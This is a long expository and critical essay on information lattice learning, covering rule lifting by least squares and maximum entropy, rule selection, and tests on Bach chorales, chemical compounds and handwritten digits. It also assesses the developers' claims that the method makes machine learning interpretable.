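*Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy* (Csiszar, 1991) derives each method from a small set of axioms about consistent selection, so neither is arbitrary. Under least squares, an odd face of the die has 0.067 more probability than an even face of the same size class, whereas under maximum entropy it has 1.5 times as much.

Adding and multiplying give similar results for mild rules but not for strong ones. Suppose that odd and small both have probability 0.9. Maximum entropy gives face 6, which is neither, a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The least-squares formula would give it a negative probability, so the requirement that probabilities be at least zero makes it zero. A six is then impossible in the least-squares reconstruction, although the two rules allow it.

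Both methods also depend on how we list the possible outcomes. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of an object about which we know nothing. If we distinguish only between colourful and not colourful, maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If we instead use three properties, red, blue and green, there are eight combinations, and seven of them include at least one colour, so the probability of "colourful" rises to 7/8 without any new evidence.

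A rule about whether a chord's soprano is above its bass also lifts to a different distribution if we extend the soprano's range by an octave, because the rule's cells then contain different numbers of chords. Halpern and Koller prove that any method that avoids this dependence on the choice of outcomes, and also ignores irrelevant information, can conclude essentially nothing beyond what the premises guarantee. For the two die rules, the premises guarantee only a range from 0.3 to 0.6, so getting a single number requires accepting some of this dependence.

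### What lifting loses

The next table compares the true die with three reconstructions. The last reconstruction also uses the rule on the join, which gives {1,3}, {2,4}, {5} and {6} their true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Face | True | Two rules, least squares | Two rules, maximum entropy | With the join rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
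| 3 | 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.183 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Yu and colleagues identify two causes of error. One is that the partitions may be too coarse, even when combined. Neither odd/even nor small/large separates face 1 from face 3, so no rule on these partitions or their join can show that a three is three times as likely as a one. This coarseness accounts for nearly all the error here, since adding the join rule reduces the total squared error of the least-squares reconstruction by only about 3%.

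The other cause is the preference for uniformity. We can isolate it by using the rules on odd/even and pairs, whose join separates all six faces. Least squares then gives face 1 a probability of 0.183 and face 2 a probability of 0.117, but the true values are 0.1 and 0.2. Under the two rules, odd faces are more likely overall, and least squares spreads this advantage evenly over the three pairs, even though the even face is more likely in the first pair.

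Yu and Varshney point out that whether a rule on the join is worth adding depends on how strongly the two features interact. On this die, the interaction hardly matters because 0.40 is so close to 0.42. Suppose another die has probabilities of 0.6 for {1,3}, 0.1 for {2,4}, zero for {5} and 0.3 for {6}. It has the same two rules, odd 0.6 and small 0.7, so it has the same reconstruction, in which a five comes up about 18% of the time, even though this die never lands on five. The join rule corrects that large error, but a person has to take in four probabilities instead of two short statements about parity and size.

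### Many rules at once

Yu, Li and Varshney (2017), in *Probabilistic Rule Realization and Selection*, write any collection of rules as a single matrix equation, Ap = b. Each row of A stands for one cell and has a 1 for every outcome in that cell and a 0 elsewhere. The vector p lists the unknown probabilities, and b lists the probabilities that the rules assign. The two die rules look like this:

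| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Only three of the four equations are independent, because the first two rows add up to a row of ones and so do the last two. With six unknowns, this leaves three free quantities: t, the split between faces 1 and 3, and the split between faces 2 and 4.

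The columns for faces 1 and 3 are identical, and so are those for 2 and 4. Outcomes with identical columns belong to the same cell of the join, since every rule treats them alike. A program can therefore solve a smaller problem, with one unknown per cell of the join, and then divide each cell's probability equally among its members. For the die, this removes only two unknowns. The reduction can be much larger for music, where four voices, each taking one of 54 pitches or a rest, can form 55⁴ chords, about nine million.

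### Rules that conflict

Rules projected from one distribution cannot conflict, because that distribution satisfies them all. Rules from different sources, such as different musical contexts, can conflict. Suppose one set of rolls gives {1,2,3,4} a probability of 0.7, and another gives the three pairs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second rule implies that {1,2,3,4} has probability 0.5, so no distribution satisfies both. Minimizing the total squared error, with equal weight on every cell, gives {1,2,3,4} a probability of about 0.61, which satisfies neither rule.

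A compromise of this kind can be the right answer, as it can when statisticians publish artificial data in place of private records. They add random noise to summary tables to protect individuals, and the noisy tables then contradict one another. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to current practice, describes the usual reconstruction as a least-squares fit over probability distributions. In a demonstration with 1,000 records, *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) fitted one distribution to two noisy tables, one of sex by labour-force status and the other of labour-force status by schooling. The fit reduced the tables' errors by about 15% and 8%, respectively. The compromise works here because both noisy tables come from the same true table.

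Conflicting rules of composition may have no single truth behind them, and Yu, Li and Varshney argue that a human composer would follow some rules exactly and disregard others. Their method therefore looks for a distribution p and a set of weights w at the same time. It minimizes

Σ wᵢ(Aᵢp − bᵢ)² + λₚ × (penalty on p) + λ_w × (penalty on w),

where i runs over all the cells of all the rules, and Aᵢ is the row of A for cell i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The penalty on p favours distributions that are spread out. The method alternates between two steps:

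1. Keep the weights fixed and find the best distribution.
2. Keep the distribution fixed and find the best weights, which tends to take weight away from rules that fit badly.

The penalty on the weights has two parts. The first treats all the cells of a rule as a block. When λ_w is above a known threshold, this ensures that the method keeps or drops each rule as a whole, instead of keeping a few convenient cells. But with this part alone, one rule and ten compatible rules could score equally well. The second part is the sum of the squared weights. If M cells share the weight equally, this sum is 1/M, so it falls as the method keeps more cells. As λ_w increases, the method keeps more rules but satisfies them less exactly, and in the limit it keeps them all.

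Yu and colleagues also prove that if there is no penalty on p and the method settles on fully compatible rules, no other compatible set has more cells in total. In the die example, a compatible solution would have to keep the three-cell rule on pairs and drop the two-cell small/large rule. This criterion is questionable for a method meant to help people understand, because it favours rules with more cells, which are harder to grasp.

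### The 2017 experiments

The first experiment used two artificial sets of five rules on a space of 600 outcomes. In each set, rules 1 and 2 were compatible with each other, as were rules 3 and 4, but no other combination was. The first pair had 130 cells and the second had 120 in one set, and these numbers were reversed in the other. At settings with no error, the method chose the pair with more cells both times, as the theorem predicts. It took about 27 seconds on average, compared with 41 for a general-purpose solver.

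The second experiment used 16 rules from MUS-ROVER for choosing the next chord in a four-part chorale. Weighting all the rules equally satisfied none of them exactly, whereas the selective method satisfied the rules it kept almost exactly. Yu and colleagues then compared two neighbouring settings. The second replaced rules 6 and 8 with rules 1 and 7, increased the total number of cells from 2,166 to 2,312, and raised the error only slightly.

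Yu and colleagues prefer the second selection. It replaces a rule about the tenor with one about the bass, and listeners notice the outer voices more. It also replaces a feature that has no name in music theory with the interval between soprano and tenor, which helps determine how widely spaced a chord is. These are sensible musical reasons, but Yu and colleagues applied them only after the method had made its selection by fit and number of cells.

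In the NIPS reviews of *Probabilistic Rule Realization and Selection* (2017), one reviewer praised the writing but objected that the paper had a single niche application and no empirical validation on it. Another asked for a baseline comparison. The objection about validation is fair, because the experiments show that the method solves its optimization problem but not that the chords it favours are better. The alternating steps can also settle on a suboptimal solution or cycle among equally good ones. Yu and colleagues regard the cycling as an advantage in music, where several good answers are welcome.

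### Rules as a graphical model

A probabilistic graphical model represents a distribution over many variables by a diagram of how they are related. Yu and Varshney (2026) express information lattice learning in these terms. Each outcome belongs to one cell of a partition, and a quotient variable records which one. A rule is the marginal distribution of this variable, which gives the probability of each cell. A set of rules therefore constrains the full distribution.

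Under maximum-entropy lifting, the reconstructed distribution is a product with one factor for each partition. The steps of iterative proportional fitting have already produced these factors for the die:

q(x) = 1/6 × f(parity of x) × g(size of x),

where f is 1.2 for odd and 0.8 for even, and g is 1.05 for small and 0.9 for large. For face 5, this gives 1/6 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model is log-linear because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. We can draw it as a factor graph, which connects each factor to the variables it depends on. For a chord with four voices, a factor for the bass's pitch class connects to the bass alone, while a factor for the order of the voices connects to all four. Factors of the second kind can make computation expensive.

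*Updating Probabilities* takes the same product form from theorems that Csiszár published in 1975, and *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy* (2019) uses it to reconstruct private data. Only the link to tagged partitions is new, and it gives every factor a description that a person can read. The product form does not generally hold for least squares, which information lattice learning normally uses. The translation is therefore exact for the constraints, but the factor graph describes a variant of the method.

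Yu and Varshney warn against reading the partition lattice itself as a Bayesian network. Arrows in a Bayesian network show how variables depend on one another, and missing arrows imply that some variables are independent, at least once we know certain others. An edge in the lattice means only that one partition is coarser than another. For example, no edge connects odd/even with small/large, but the two are dependent on the biased die. A roll is both odd and small with probability 0.40, while independence would require 0.42.

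The rules also do not state the effects of interventions. Suppose Jerry plays a higher key than Tom 97% of the time. If we made Tom play higher keys, Jerry might move up to stay above him or might carry on as before, and the rule is compatible with both. The 2023 paper describes the method as offering a form of causal inference, but the 2026 paper more cautiously says that causal claims need further assumptions. The 2026 paper is right, because projection only adds up observed frequencies.

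### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule gives one cell a probability of 1, as in "Jerry always plays higher". A soft rule allows exceptions. In Yu and Varshney's examples, Jerry plays higher with probability 0.97 and Tom plays a black key with probability 0.83. The entropy of a rule measures how far it is from being hard. It is 0 bits for a hard rule, about 0.19 for the rule about Jerry, about 0.66 for the rule about Tom, and 1 for an even split between two cells.

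Low entropy makes a rule easy to remember but does not make it informative. The coarsest partition has a single cell with probability 1, so its rule has zero entropy and is true of any data. To judge whether a rule is informative, we also need to know what the probability would be without any pattern. Jerry's key is higher in 66 of the 144 possible pairs of notes, or 46%, and 5 of Tom's 12 keys are black, or 42%. The probabilities in both rules are far from these values, so both rules are informative.

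Hard rules are also risky to infer from small samples. If a rule gives a cell probability zero, every outcome in it has probability zero, and no other rule can change that. Loukas and Chung distinguish structural zeros, which stand for impossible outcomes, from sampling zeros, which occur when the sample happens to miss something rare and which more data will remove. In Bach's chorales, for example, the rule that higher voices sing higher notes looks almost hard, but the four-part data contain a few exceptions that a smaller sample could easily have missed.

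### Conditional rules

The rules so far describe one outcome at a time, but music depends on sequence. A conditional rule gives the probabilities of the next cell given the current one. MUS-ROVER learned from 370 of Bach's chorales that after a dominant seventh chord (G–B–D–F in C major), the most likely next chord is the tonic triad (C–E–G) with its root doubled. Some conditional rules use more context. One gives the probabilities of the next chord type after a particular pair of chord types, and reproduces a standard formula for ending a phrase.

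Both the context and the prediction are cells, or chord types, rather than individual chords. This helps because most exact chord sequences are rare. There are about nine million possible chords, so a particular pair may never occur in the data even if the corresponding pair of types occurs often.

Some patterns appear only when we compare a conditional rule with the unconditional rule on the same partition. Yu, Varshney and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Interpretable Musical Compositional Rules and Traces*, looked at the interval between soprano and bass, treating intervals that differ by whole octaves as the same. An octave between these voices is much less likely immediately after another octave than it is overall, which is the textbook rule against parallel octaves. The learned rules also show that a tritone, a dissonant interval of six semitones, usually leads to a third or its inversion,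 in line with music theory. But it sometimes leads to a minor seventh, which delays the resolution.

Conditional rules are easy to read backwards. For example, a rule that most dominant sevenths lead to a tonic triad does not imply that most tonic triads follow a dominant seventh. In *Human Evaluation of Interpretability* (Yu, Taube and colleagues, 2020), this mistake was a major reason students lost marks when interpreting such rules.

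A subtler problem is that chaining conditional rules to predict several steps ahead can give wrong probabilities. Take a tune that repeats C, D, E forever, and group its notes into {C,D} and {E}. After a note from {C,D}, the next note is E half the time. Applying this rule twice gives a probability of one quarter that the next two notes are both from {C,D}. This never happens, because C is always followed by D and then E, and D is always followed by E. The rule misses this because it averages over C and D.

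In a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one, a partition avoids this problem exactly when it is strongly lumpable. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) defines this to mean that all members of a cell have the same probability of moving to any given cell. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the sequence of cells is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the partition is strongly lumpable.

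In the tune, {C,D} fails the condition, but a longer context fixes this. After two notes from {C,D}, the next note is always E, and after E and then a note from {C,D}, the next is always D. In real music, longer contexts are rarer, so the probabilities of what follows them are harder to estimate. Coarser cells make the contexts more common, but they may combine chords that are followed by different chords.

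## Learning a small set of rules from music, molecules and digits

Every distribution has a rule on every partition, so a lattice of hundreds of partitions yields hundreds of true statements about the same data. Information lattice learning has to pick out a few that are easy to state and together account for much of the data. Yu and colleagues first build the lattice, before any data arrive, and then search it for rules that explain a particular data set.

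### Phase one: building the lattice

The program generates tagged partitions from the seed functions and symmetries described earlier. When two tags belong to the same partition, it keeps one copy of the partition with both tags. It then orders the partitions from coarser to finer and adds missing joins and meets.

To compare two partitions, the program goes through the elements and tries to assign each cell of the partition with more cells to a single cell of the other. When it compares the pairs partition of the die with the odd/even partition, face 1 places {1,2} in the odd cell, but face 2 places it in the even cell. Neither partition is therefore coarser, and the program can stop after two faces. Often the tags make the comparison unnecessary, because if one tag is another tag with a further function applied, its partition cannot be finer than the other's.

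Joins and meets take the most computation. Twenty partitions can have about a million joins, since every subset of them may have a different one. Long combinations are also hard to understand. A join that sorts objects by both colour and size is easy to follow, but a meet of several such joins is not. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend completing the lattice only if the starting collection is small, adding only joins if it is moderate, and adding nothing if it is large. In practice, phase two often searches only part of a lattice.

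### Entropy as a measure of simplicity

Phase two treats a rule as simple if its entropy is low. The entropy of a rule r is

H(r) = −Σ r(C) log₂ r(C), summed over every cell C,

where cells with probability zero add nothing. The unit is the bit. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we need to find out which cell an outcome is in. On the biased die, small/large has an entropy of 0.88 bits, odd/even 0.97, pairs 1.57, and the finest partition 2.45.

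Merging cells never raises the entropy. The program can therefore start at the coarsest partition, work towards finer ones, and abandon a branch as soon as a rule exceeds the limit, because everything finer on that branch exceeds it too.

Some limit is necessary because the finest partition always reproduces the data perfectly. The original MUS-ROVER shows what happens between the extremes. Instead of a fixed cap, Yu and colleagues used a weight that balanced low entropy against closeness to Bach. They then counted how many rules the system needed to come within a set distance of Bach's distribution of chords:

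| Weight on closeness | First six rules | Rules needed | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Which of two voices is higher | More than 20 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | Mostly the order of the voices | 12 | 4.97 |
| 1.0 | Mostly the exact pitches of three voices | 6 | 8.63 |

The six rules in the last row come close to Bach quickly, but a table of exact pitches for three voices is nearly a list of his chords. The rules in the top row are easy to remember, but someone could follow them and still write music that sounds nothing like Bach.

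Entropy does not measure how hard the tag is to understand. A rule about "the remainder after dividing the difference by 8" can have low entropy and still puzzle a reader. Yu and Varshney propose minimizing a sum of four terms: the reconstruction error, the number of rules, their total entropy, and the complexity of their descriptions. The last term would address this problem, but they leave open how to measure that complexity.

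### Phase two: adding one rule at a time

With a cap on entropy in place, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with no rules, so that the reconstructed distribution is uniform.
2. List the partitions whose rules have entropy within the cap. Leave out any that are already in use or coarser than one in use.
3. On each listed partition, compare the rule of the reconstruction with the rule of the data, and choose the partition where they differ most.
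4. Add the data's rule on that partition, and drop any earlier rule on a coarser partition.
5. Lift the rules to get a new reconstruction, and return to step 2.

The search stops when the largest difference falls below a threshold or no partitions remain. The program can then raise the cap and continue. It outputs the whole sequence of rules and reconstructions, which Yu and colleagues call a rule trace.

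We can run this on the biased die, using its lattice of six partitions and measuring differences by the sum of squares. We set the cap at 1 bit, which allows odd/even and small/large. The uniform distribution gives odd a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.6 in the data, and small a probability of 0.667, compared with 0.7. The difference is larger for odd/even, so the program adds that rule first. The new reconstruction still gives small a probability of 0.667 instead of 0.7, so the program adds small/large next.

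No other useful rule fits under the cap. Raising the cap to 1.6 bits admits pairs. For these, the reconstruction gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, while the data give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The program adds the rule on pairs and drops the coarser small/large rule.

| Cap | Rule added | Squared difference on its partition | Rules kept | Squared error over the six faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | – | None | 0.0333 |
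| 1 bit | Odd/even | 0.0200 | Odd/even | 0.0267 |
| 1 bit | Small/large | 0.0022 | Odd/even, small/large | 0.0258 |
| 1.6 bits | Pairs | 0.0050 | Odd/even, pairs | 0.0233 |

The two remaining rules are easy to state, but they leave 70% of the original squared error. Yu and colleagues accept such errors because they put simplicity ahead of accuracy when the two conflict.

The same replacement happens in their demonstration on a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7. Two early rules give the total ink in strips seven pixels wide, one for vertical strips and the other for horizontal. A later rule gives the ink in each seven-by-seven-pixel block and replaces both.

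Step 3 is a shortcut. The direct method would add each candidate rule in turn, lift the whole set, and measure the error over all outcomes. The shortcut needs only one lifting per round, but it can lead to a different rule because it ignores the size of each cell. A difference of 0.1 matters more in a cell with one member than in a cell with fifty.

An antichain is a set of partitions in which none is coarser than another. Requiring the partitions to form an antichain prevents the most obvious repetition, but several rules together can still imply another. In one MUS-ROVER trace, the first seven or eight rules implied the eleventh.

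The search is also greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Yu and colleagues criticized agglomerative clustering for being greedy. Their own search can partly correct for this by replacing a rule with a finer one, but it never goes back to try a different first rule.

### Two voices in Bach's chorales

The simplest musical test used only the soprano and bass of Bach's chorales, all transposed to C. Yu and colleagues set the first cap at 0.2 and raised it in steps of 3. Measured in bits, a cap of 0.2 admits a rule with two cells only if one of them has about 97% of the probability. The search found five rules, in this order:

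| What the tag describes | What the rule gives | Name in music theory |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two notes | Soprano above bass, almost always | No voice crossing |
| Each note number divided by 8, rounded down, after sorting | Higher note mostly 64–79, lower note mostly 40–63 | Voice ranges |
| Soprano, remainder after division by 12 | Mostly the white keys | Diatonic scale |
| Bass, remainder after division by 12 | Mostly the white keys | Diatonic scale |
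| Difference, remainder after division by 12 | Mostly unisons, thirds, fifths and sixths | Consonant intervals |

These are most of the basic rules students learn for writing two voices together, apart from those about how one chord follows another. This is a success for a program that started with arithmetic and a score. People supplied the names in the last column, however, and the match is not always exact. The voice ranges begin and end at multiples of 8 because the seed list divides by 8, not because singers' voices stop there. The tag also refers only to the higher and lower note, which we can identify as soprano and bass from the rule about voice crossing.

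### The syllabus test

The full music system learns from all four voices of 370 chorales. It first learns rules without context, then uses them as the starting point for rules conditioned on one earlier chord, then two, and so on.

To find out how much known theory the system recovers, Yu and colleagues listed 75 topics from a music theory review course at the University of Illinois. They set seven aside because the system received only pitches and durations, which don't include accents or how notes are spelled. For example, a German sixth chord uses the same piano keys as a dominant seventh, and musicians tell them apart on paper by how one note is written.

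The system covered 45 of the remaining 68 topics, or 66%. Twenty-seven of these 45 topics concern successions of chords or notes and depend on conditional rules. Identifying a passing tone, which fills the gap between two notes of a melody, requires three consecutive chords.

Of the 23 missed topics, 18 involve structure over longer stretches of time, such as changes of key, sonata form, and harmonic function (the tendency of a chord to move on or to stay at rest). The system groups chords and then analyzes the transitions between groups, but these topics would require it to group the transitions themselves. Yu, Varshney and colleagues estimate in *(Re)discovering Laws of Music Theory Using Information Lattice Learning* that this extension could raise coverage to 93% of the 68 topics. The other five need special encodings that the lattice does not contain.

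The 66% figure needs some care, partly because the covered topics include pitch, pitch class, interval and interval class, which are definitions whose partitions were in the lattice before the program processed any Bach. Covering these topics shows that the seed functions can express them, whereas a rule like "avoid parallel octaves" had to be learned from the data. The test also measures only how much of the syllabus appears among the rules, not how many of the system's rules a musician would recognize or find useful, and the 2016 rule book already had 63 rules for single chords and many more for successions. In addition, Yu and colleagues themselves matched the topics to the rules.

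They describe their work as nearly alone in automating music theory. *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014) lists several earlier programs that learned rules from music. In 1995, Morales and Morales built a system that learned rules of counterpoint from examples and templates. In 1999, Spangler used information theory to extract rules of harmony from examples, with the aim of harmonizing chorales in Bach's style in real time. The newer work differs mainly in aiming to produce rules for people to read.

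### New musical ideas

Yu and colleagues also report rules that interested music theorists at Illinois. One concerns the "interval of intervals", the difference between neighbouring intervals in a chord. C–E–G has intervals of 4 and 3 semitones, which gives a difference of −1, while C–E flat–G has intervals of 3 and 4, which gives +1. This difference recurred in several rule traces, though music theory courses do not normally teach it.

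The best-known example is "figured soprano". In figured bass, a notation from Bach's time, a musician writes a bass note and adds numbers for the intervals above it. Figured soprano starts from the top note and works down. Yu and colleagues compared the entropy of Bach's chords when described from each of the four voices:

| Voice used as the starting point | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Bass | 4.34 |
| Soprano | 4.76 |
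| Alto | 4.78 |
| Tenor | 4.80 |

The bass clearly gives the simplest description, which supports traditional practice. Yu and colleagues present the soprano as the next best, but it leads the alto by only 0.02, and the data show little difference among the three upper voices.

The idea may still be useful to composers. Casey Sokol, who teaches music at York University, independently developed exercises in figured soprano, and Yu and colleagues cite this as confirmation. Sokol wrote that the exercises are "not anything new in their ideation". His work shows that a musician can find the approach useful, but it is not evidence of how well the approach explains Bach.

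### Rules from chemical compounds

For chemistry, Yu and colleagues kept the same lattice and settings and replaced note numbers with atomic numbers. They took two-element compounds from the Materials Project, a materials database, and included only the first twenty elements, hydrogen to calcium. The data record which ordered pairs of elements occur in a formula. In NaCl, for example, sodium is the first element and chlorine the second.

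| What the tag describes | Most common values | Reading by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Element 2, divided by 18 and rounded down | 0 only | Never argon, potassium or calcium |
| Element 2, remainder after division by 8 | 1, 0, 7, 6 | Halogens and hydrogen, then the groups of oxygen, nitrogen and carbon |
| Element 1, remainder after division by 8 | 3, 4, 6, 5 | Alkali metals, alkaline earth metals, then the groups of carbon and boron |
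| Difference, remainder after division by 8 | 2, 6, 4 | Alkali metals with halogens, alkaline earth metals with oxygen's group |

Among the first twenty elements, the cells match the main groups of the periodic table, except that hydrogen joins the halogens. The atomic numbers of fluorine (9) and chlorine (17) leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, and those of lithium (3), sodium (11) and potassium (19) leave 3. The match holds because the table repeats every eight elements in that range, but it fails soon afterwards, when the rows become longer. Bromine is a halogen, but its atomic number, 35, leaves a remainder of 3, which puts it with the alkali metals.

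The last rule in the table is also less specific than the interpretation given for it. The atomic numbers of sodium and chlorine differ by 6, but so do those of aluminium (13) and nitrogen (7), so the cell that contains table salt also contains aluminium nitride. Sodium and fluorine differ by 2, but so do carbon (6) and oxygen (8), so the cell that contains sodium fluoride also contains carbon dioxide. Neither aluminium nitride nor carbon dioxide is a compound of an alkali metal with a halogen.

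The rule about argon, potassium and calcium was the first one the search found, and it has no exceptions in the data. It combines two unrelated facts. Argon is a noble gas and hardly ever forms compounds. Potassium and calcium form compounds readily, but chemists write such metals first, as in KF and CaO. If chemists reversed the order of their formulas, the compounds would be the same, but potassium and calcium would routinely come second.

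The three elements share a cell because their atomic numbers are at least 18 and the data stop at 20. Of the available cuts, the search selected the one that exactly matches the empty columns in the data. Division by 17 would fit less well because it would add chlorine, which often comes second, and division by 19 would leave out argon. The selected cut also separates argon from helium and neon, the elements most chemically similar to it.

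Philosophers call a grouping that reflects a real division in nature, such as the noble gases, a "natural kind". The cell {argon, potassium, calcium} is not one, although a rule about it predicts the data perfectly. If we extended the data to elements up to atomic number 35, the same cell would include bromine, and the compound KBr would break the rule. A rule about noble gases would be much more likely to hold.

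Yu and colleagues say that this rule hints at both chemistry and naming conventions. But a reader must already know some chemistry to separate the two, because neither low entropy nor a good fit distinguishes them, and the tag refers only to division by 18.

They also point out that the musical and chemical rules have nearly the same tags, except that the musical ones have 12 where the chemical ones have 8, and they compare a compound to a chord. Both subjects have a repeating scale, but the program had the same short list of functions for both, so some resemblance between the tags was likely from the start.

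### Handwritten digits

The 2023 paper also reports a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With one training example of each digit, the method classified nearly 75% of the test images correctly, and with ten it reached 90%. It beat TextCaps, a neural network designed for small data sets, at every size tested up to twenty examples per digit. In the revised preprint of *Learning from One and Only One Shot*, Yu, Mineyev and colleagues (2022) report that a later version reached 80% with one example per digit and 90% with four.

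These results are part of the history of information lattice learning, but they are not evidence for the lattice of rules. The method treats an image as a drawing on a rubber sheet and looks for the way to stretch one drawing into another with the least distortion. Moving, turning or evenly enlarging the whole sheet doesn't count as distortion, but uneven stretching does. To avoid getting stuck on a poor match, the program starts with blurred images and moves only the four corners of the sheet, then adds detail and more points. A new image gets the label of the training image it can be stretched into with the least distortion.

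This procedure produces a distance rather than a partition. If every smooth deformation counted as "the same", a 1 and a 7 would be in one cell, since a 1 bends easily into a 7. Only the distance separates them, and being a small distance apart is not transitive, because many small bends add up to a large one. The digit classifier is therefore closer to the grouping by similarity that Yu and colleagues criticized in the two-piano example, though its measure of similarity is much better. It also doesn't give probabilistic rules about what makes a 7 a 7.

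On Omniglot, a harder test with characters from many alphabets, the method had an error rate of 6.75% with one example per character, compared with 4.5% for people. Its advantage shrinks as the training set grows, since one badly written example can mislead it, and it handles only simple drawings. Wevolver's *One short learning approach inspired by human intuition* reports that a conference rejected the paper and that some reviewers doubted the approach would scale. The paper appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2025.

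### From MUS-ROVER to the information lattice transform

In the earlier music system, MUS-ROVER (2016), a "teacher" program finds the feature on which a "student" program's chords differ most from Bach's. The student then adjusts to match. MUS-ROVER II (2017) added a hierarchy of features. The 2023 algorithm keeps this loop and extends it beyond music, with lifting as the student and the search for the largest difference as the teacher.

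Later work uses the lattice in other ways. Yu and colleagues built a platform for composing music together, in which a user can combine the melody and harmony of "Happy Birthday" with the rhythm and texture of a Mozart sonata. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (Yu and Varshney, 2024) treats abstraction as a way to compress data by discarding detail while keeping some of the meaning. From a passage of Mozart, we might keep only the rhythm or only the harmony. Neither version is coarser than the other, so they compress the piece in different ways rather than by different amounts.

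They measure the distance between two abstractions by subtracting the number of cells in the meet from the number in the join. (Their paper swaps the two names.) On the die, small/large and pairs are at distance 3 − 2 = 1, while odd/even and pairs are at distance 6 − 1 = 5. They also show that, for certain codes based on reorderings, a sender can transmit a coarse version first and refine it later without using more bits in total. The biased die illustrates the simplest case. Announcing small or large takes 0.88 bits, and then announcing the pair takes another 0.69 bits on average, for a total of 1.57 bits, the same as announcing the pair at once.

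*Information Lattice Transform* (2025) presents the approach as a general first step that turns raw data into a space of learned concepts, which other programs could then use for classification, compression or creative work. The paper also suggests applications to fluid dynamics, semiconductor manufacturing and digital twins (computer models that track a physical system). It cites state-of-the-art classification as already demonstrated, but this claim refers to the rubber-sheet method and so gives little evidence about the lattice.

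In the slides for a talk, *The Information Lattice Transform*, Varshney (2025) goes further and calls information lattice learning a path to artificial general intelligence. The evidence so far is much narrower. Varshney is co-founder and chief executive of Kocree, the company behind the music platform, and the 2026 paper lists Yu at Kocree too.

No one outside the developers' circle appears to have published a test of the method. Students at Illinois interpreted some of the rules, but the developers ran that exercise too. Uptake has been slight, and Stony Brook University's research catalogue lists four citations of the 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues. An independent test would not be difficult to design. Another group could run the program on music not used in its development and ask theorists who did not build it to judge all the rules it produces, including those not found in textbooks.

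## The argument that such rules make machine learning interpretable

A reader with some training can connect many of the learned musical and chemical rules to known theory. Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that information lattice learning is "by design intrinsically interpretable". We can set out their argument in five steps:

1. People abstract by ignoring details and treating different things as the same.
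2. A partition of the data space represents an abstraction of this kind.
3. Someone who understands the feature or symmetry that generated a partition understands its cells.
4. A few low-entropy rules over such partitions can explain much of a data set.
5. A program that learns these rules is therefore interpretable by design.

Yu and Varshney describe the essence of human abstraction as "treating distinct objects as equivalent". Human categories don't quite work this way, since some members are better examples than others, but a weaker claim is enough for the argument: people can understand a partition once they know its criterion. They clearly can in some cases, such as odd and even numbers or notes an octave apart. It is harder to say whether tags and low entropy are enough to make a rule readable.

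### Interpretability by design and after the fact

One way to make a model understandable is to train whatever model predicts best and then explain its outputs with a second, simpler model. The other main way is to use only models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, call for directly readable models. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong about the original model, because if the two always matched, we could use the explanation alone.

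In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines, and explained them with simpler models, including decision trees. They chose test cases so that the explanation and the network agreed 90% of the time. Someone who followed the explanation perfectly would therefore have predicted the network's answer wrongly in one test case out of ten.

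Yu and colleagues put their method in the directly readable group. They appeal to three kinds of transparency that Zachary Lipton distinguished in a 2018 essay. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it all in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if we understand how the learning procedure behaves. Yu and colleagues address all three in one sentence, saying that their method "simulates human learning", has a decompositional nature, and comes from sound theory.

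Lipton means that a person can simulate the model, whereas the point about simulation is about a model simulating a person. A single rule meets Lipton's standard well, because anyone can check it by adding up frequencies. A set of rules does worse, because finding the most uniform distribution took some calculus even for two rules about a die, and nobody could do it by hand for 16 rules over nine million chords.

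The claim about decomposition is stronger. Each rule is true of the data on its own, so a reader can read the rules one at a time. A reader can also follow every step of the search, although a greedy search may not find the best set of rules.

Rules that come from adding up observed frequencies can't misdescribe those frequencies, so Rudin's objection doesn't apply to them. But this is partly because the method does a different job. Yu and colleagues say it is "not a classifier". A bank that has to justify refusing a loan needs to understand the model that made the decision, and rules about the distribution of past applicants would not explain that model. Yu and colleagues also suggest applying their method to the behaviour of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, or to the attention patterns of language models. The rules would then explain a system after the fact, and could miss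 part of what it does.

### What a reader learns from a tag

According to Yu and colleagues, each rule is interpretable because its tag records "the criteria by which the abstraction is made". This works well for pitch classes, whose tag is "remainder after division by 12".

A more awkward example appears in the instructions that Yu and colleagues wrote for student readers. It takes the soprano, tenor and bass of a chord and applies three operations:

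1. Replace each note number with its remainder after division by 12.
2. Take the differences between neighbouring voices.
3. Sort the differences.

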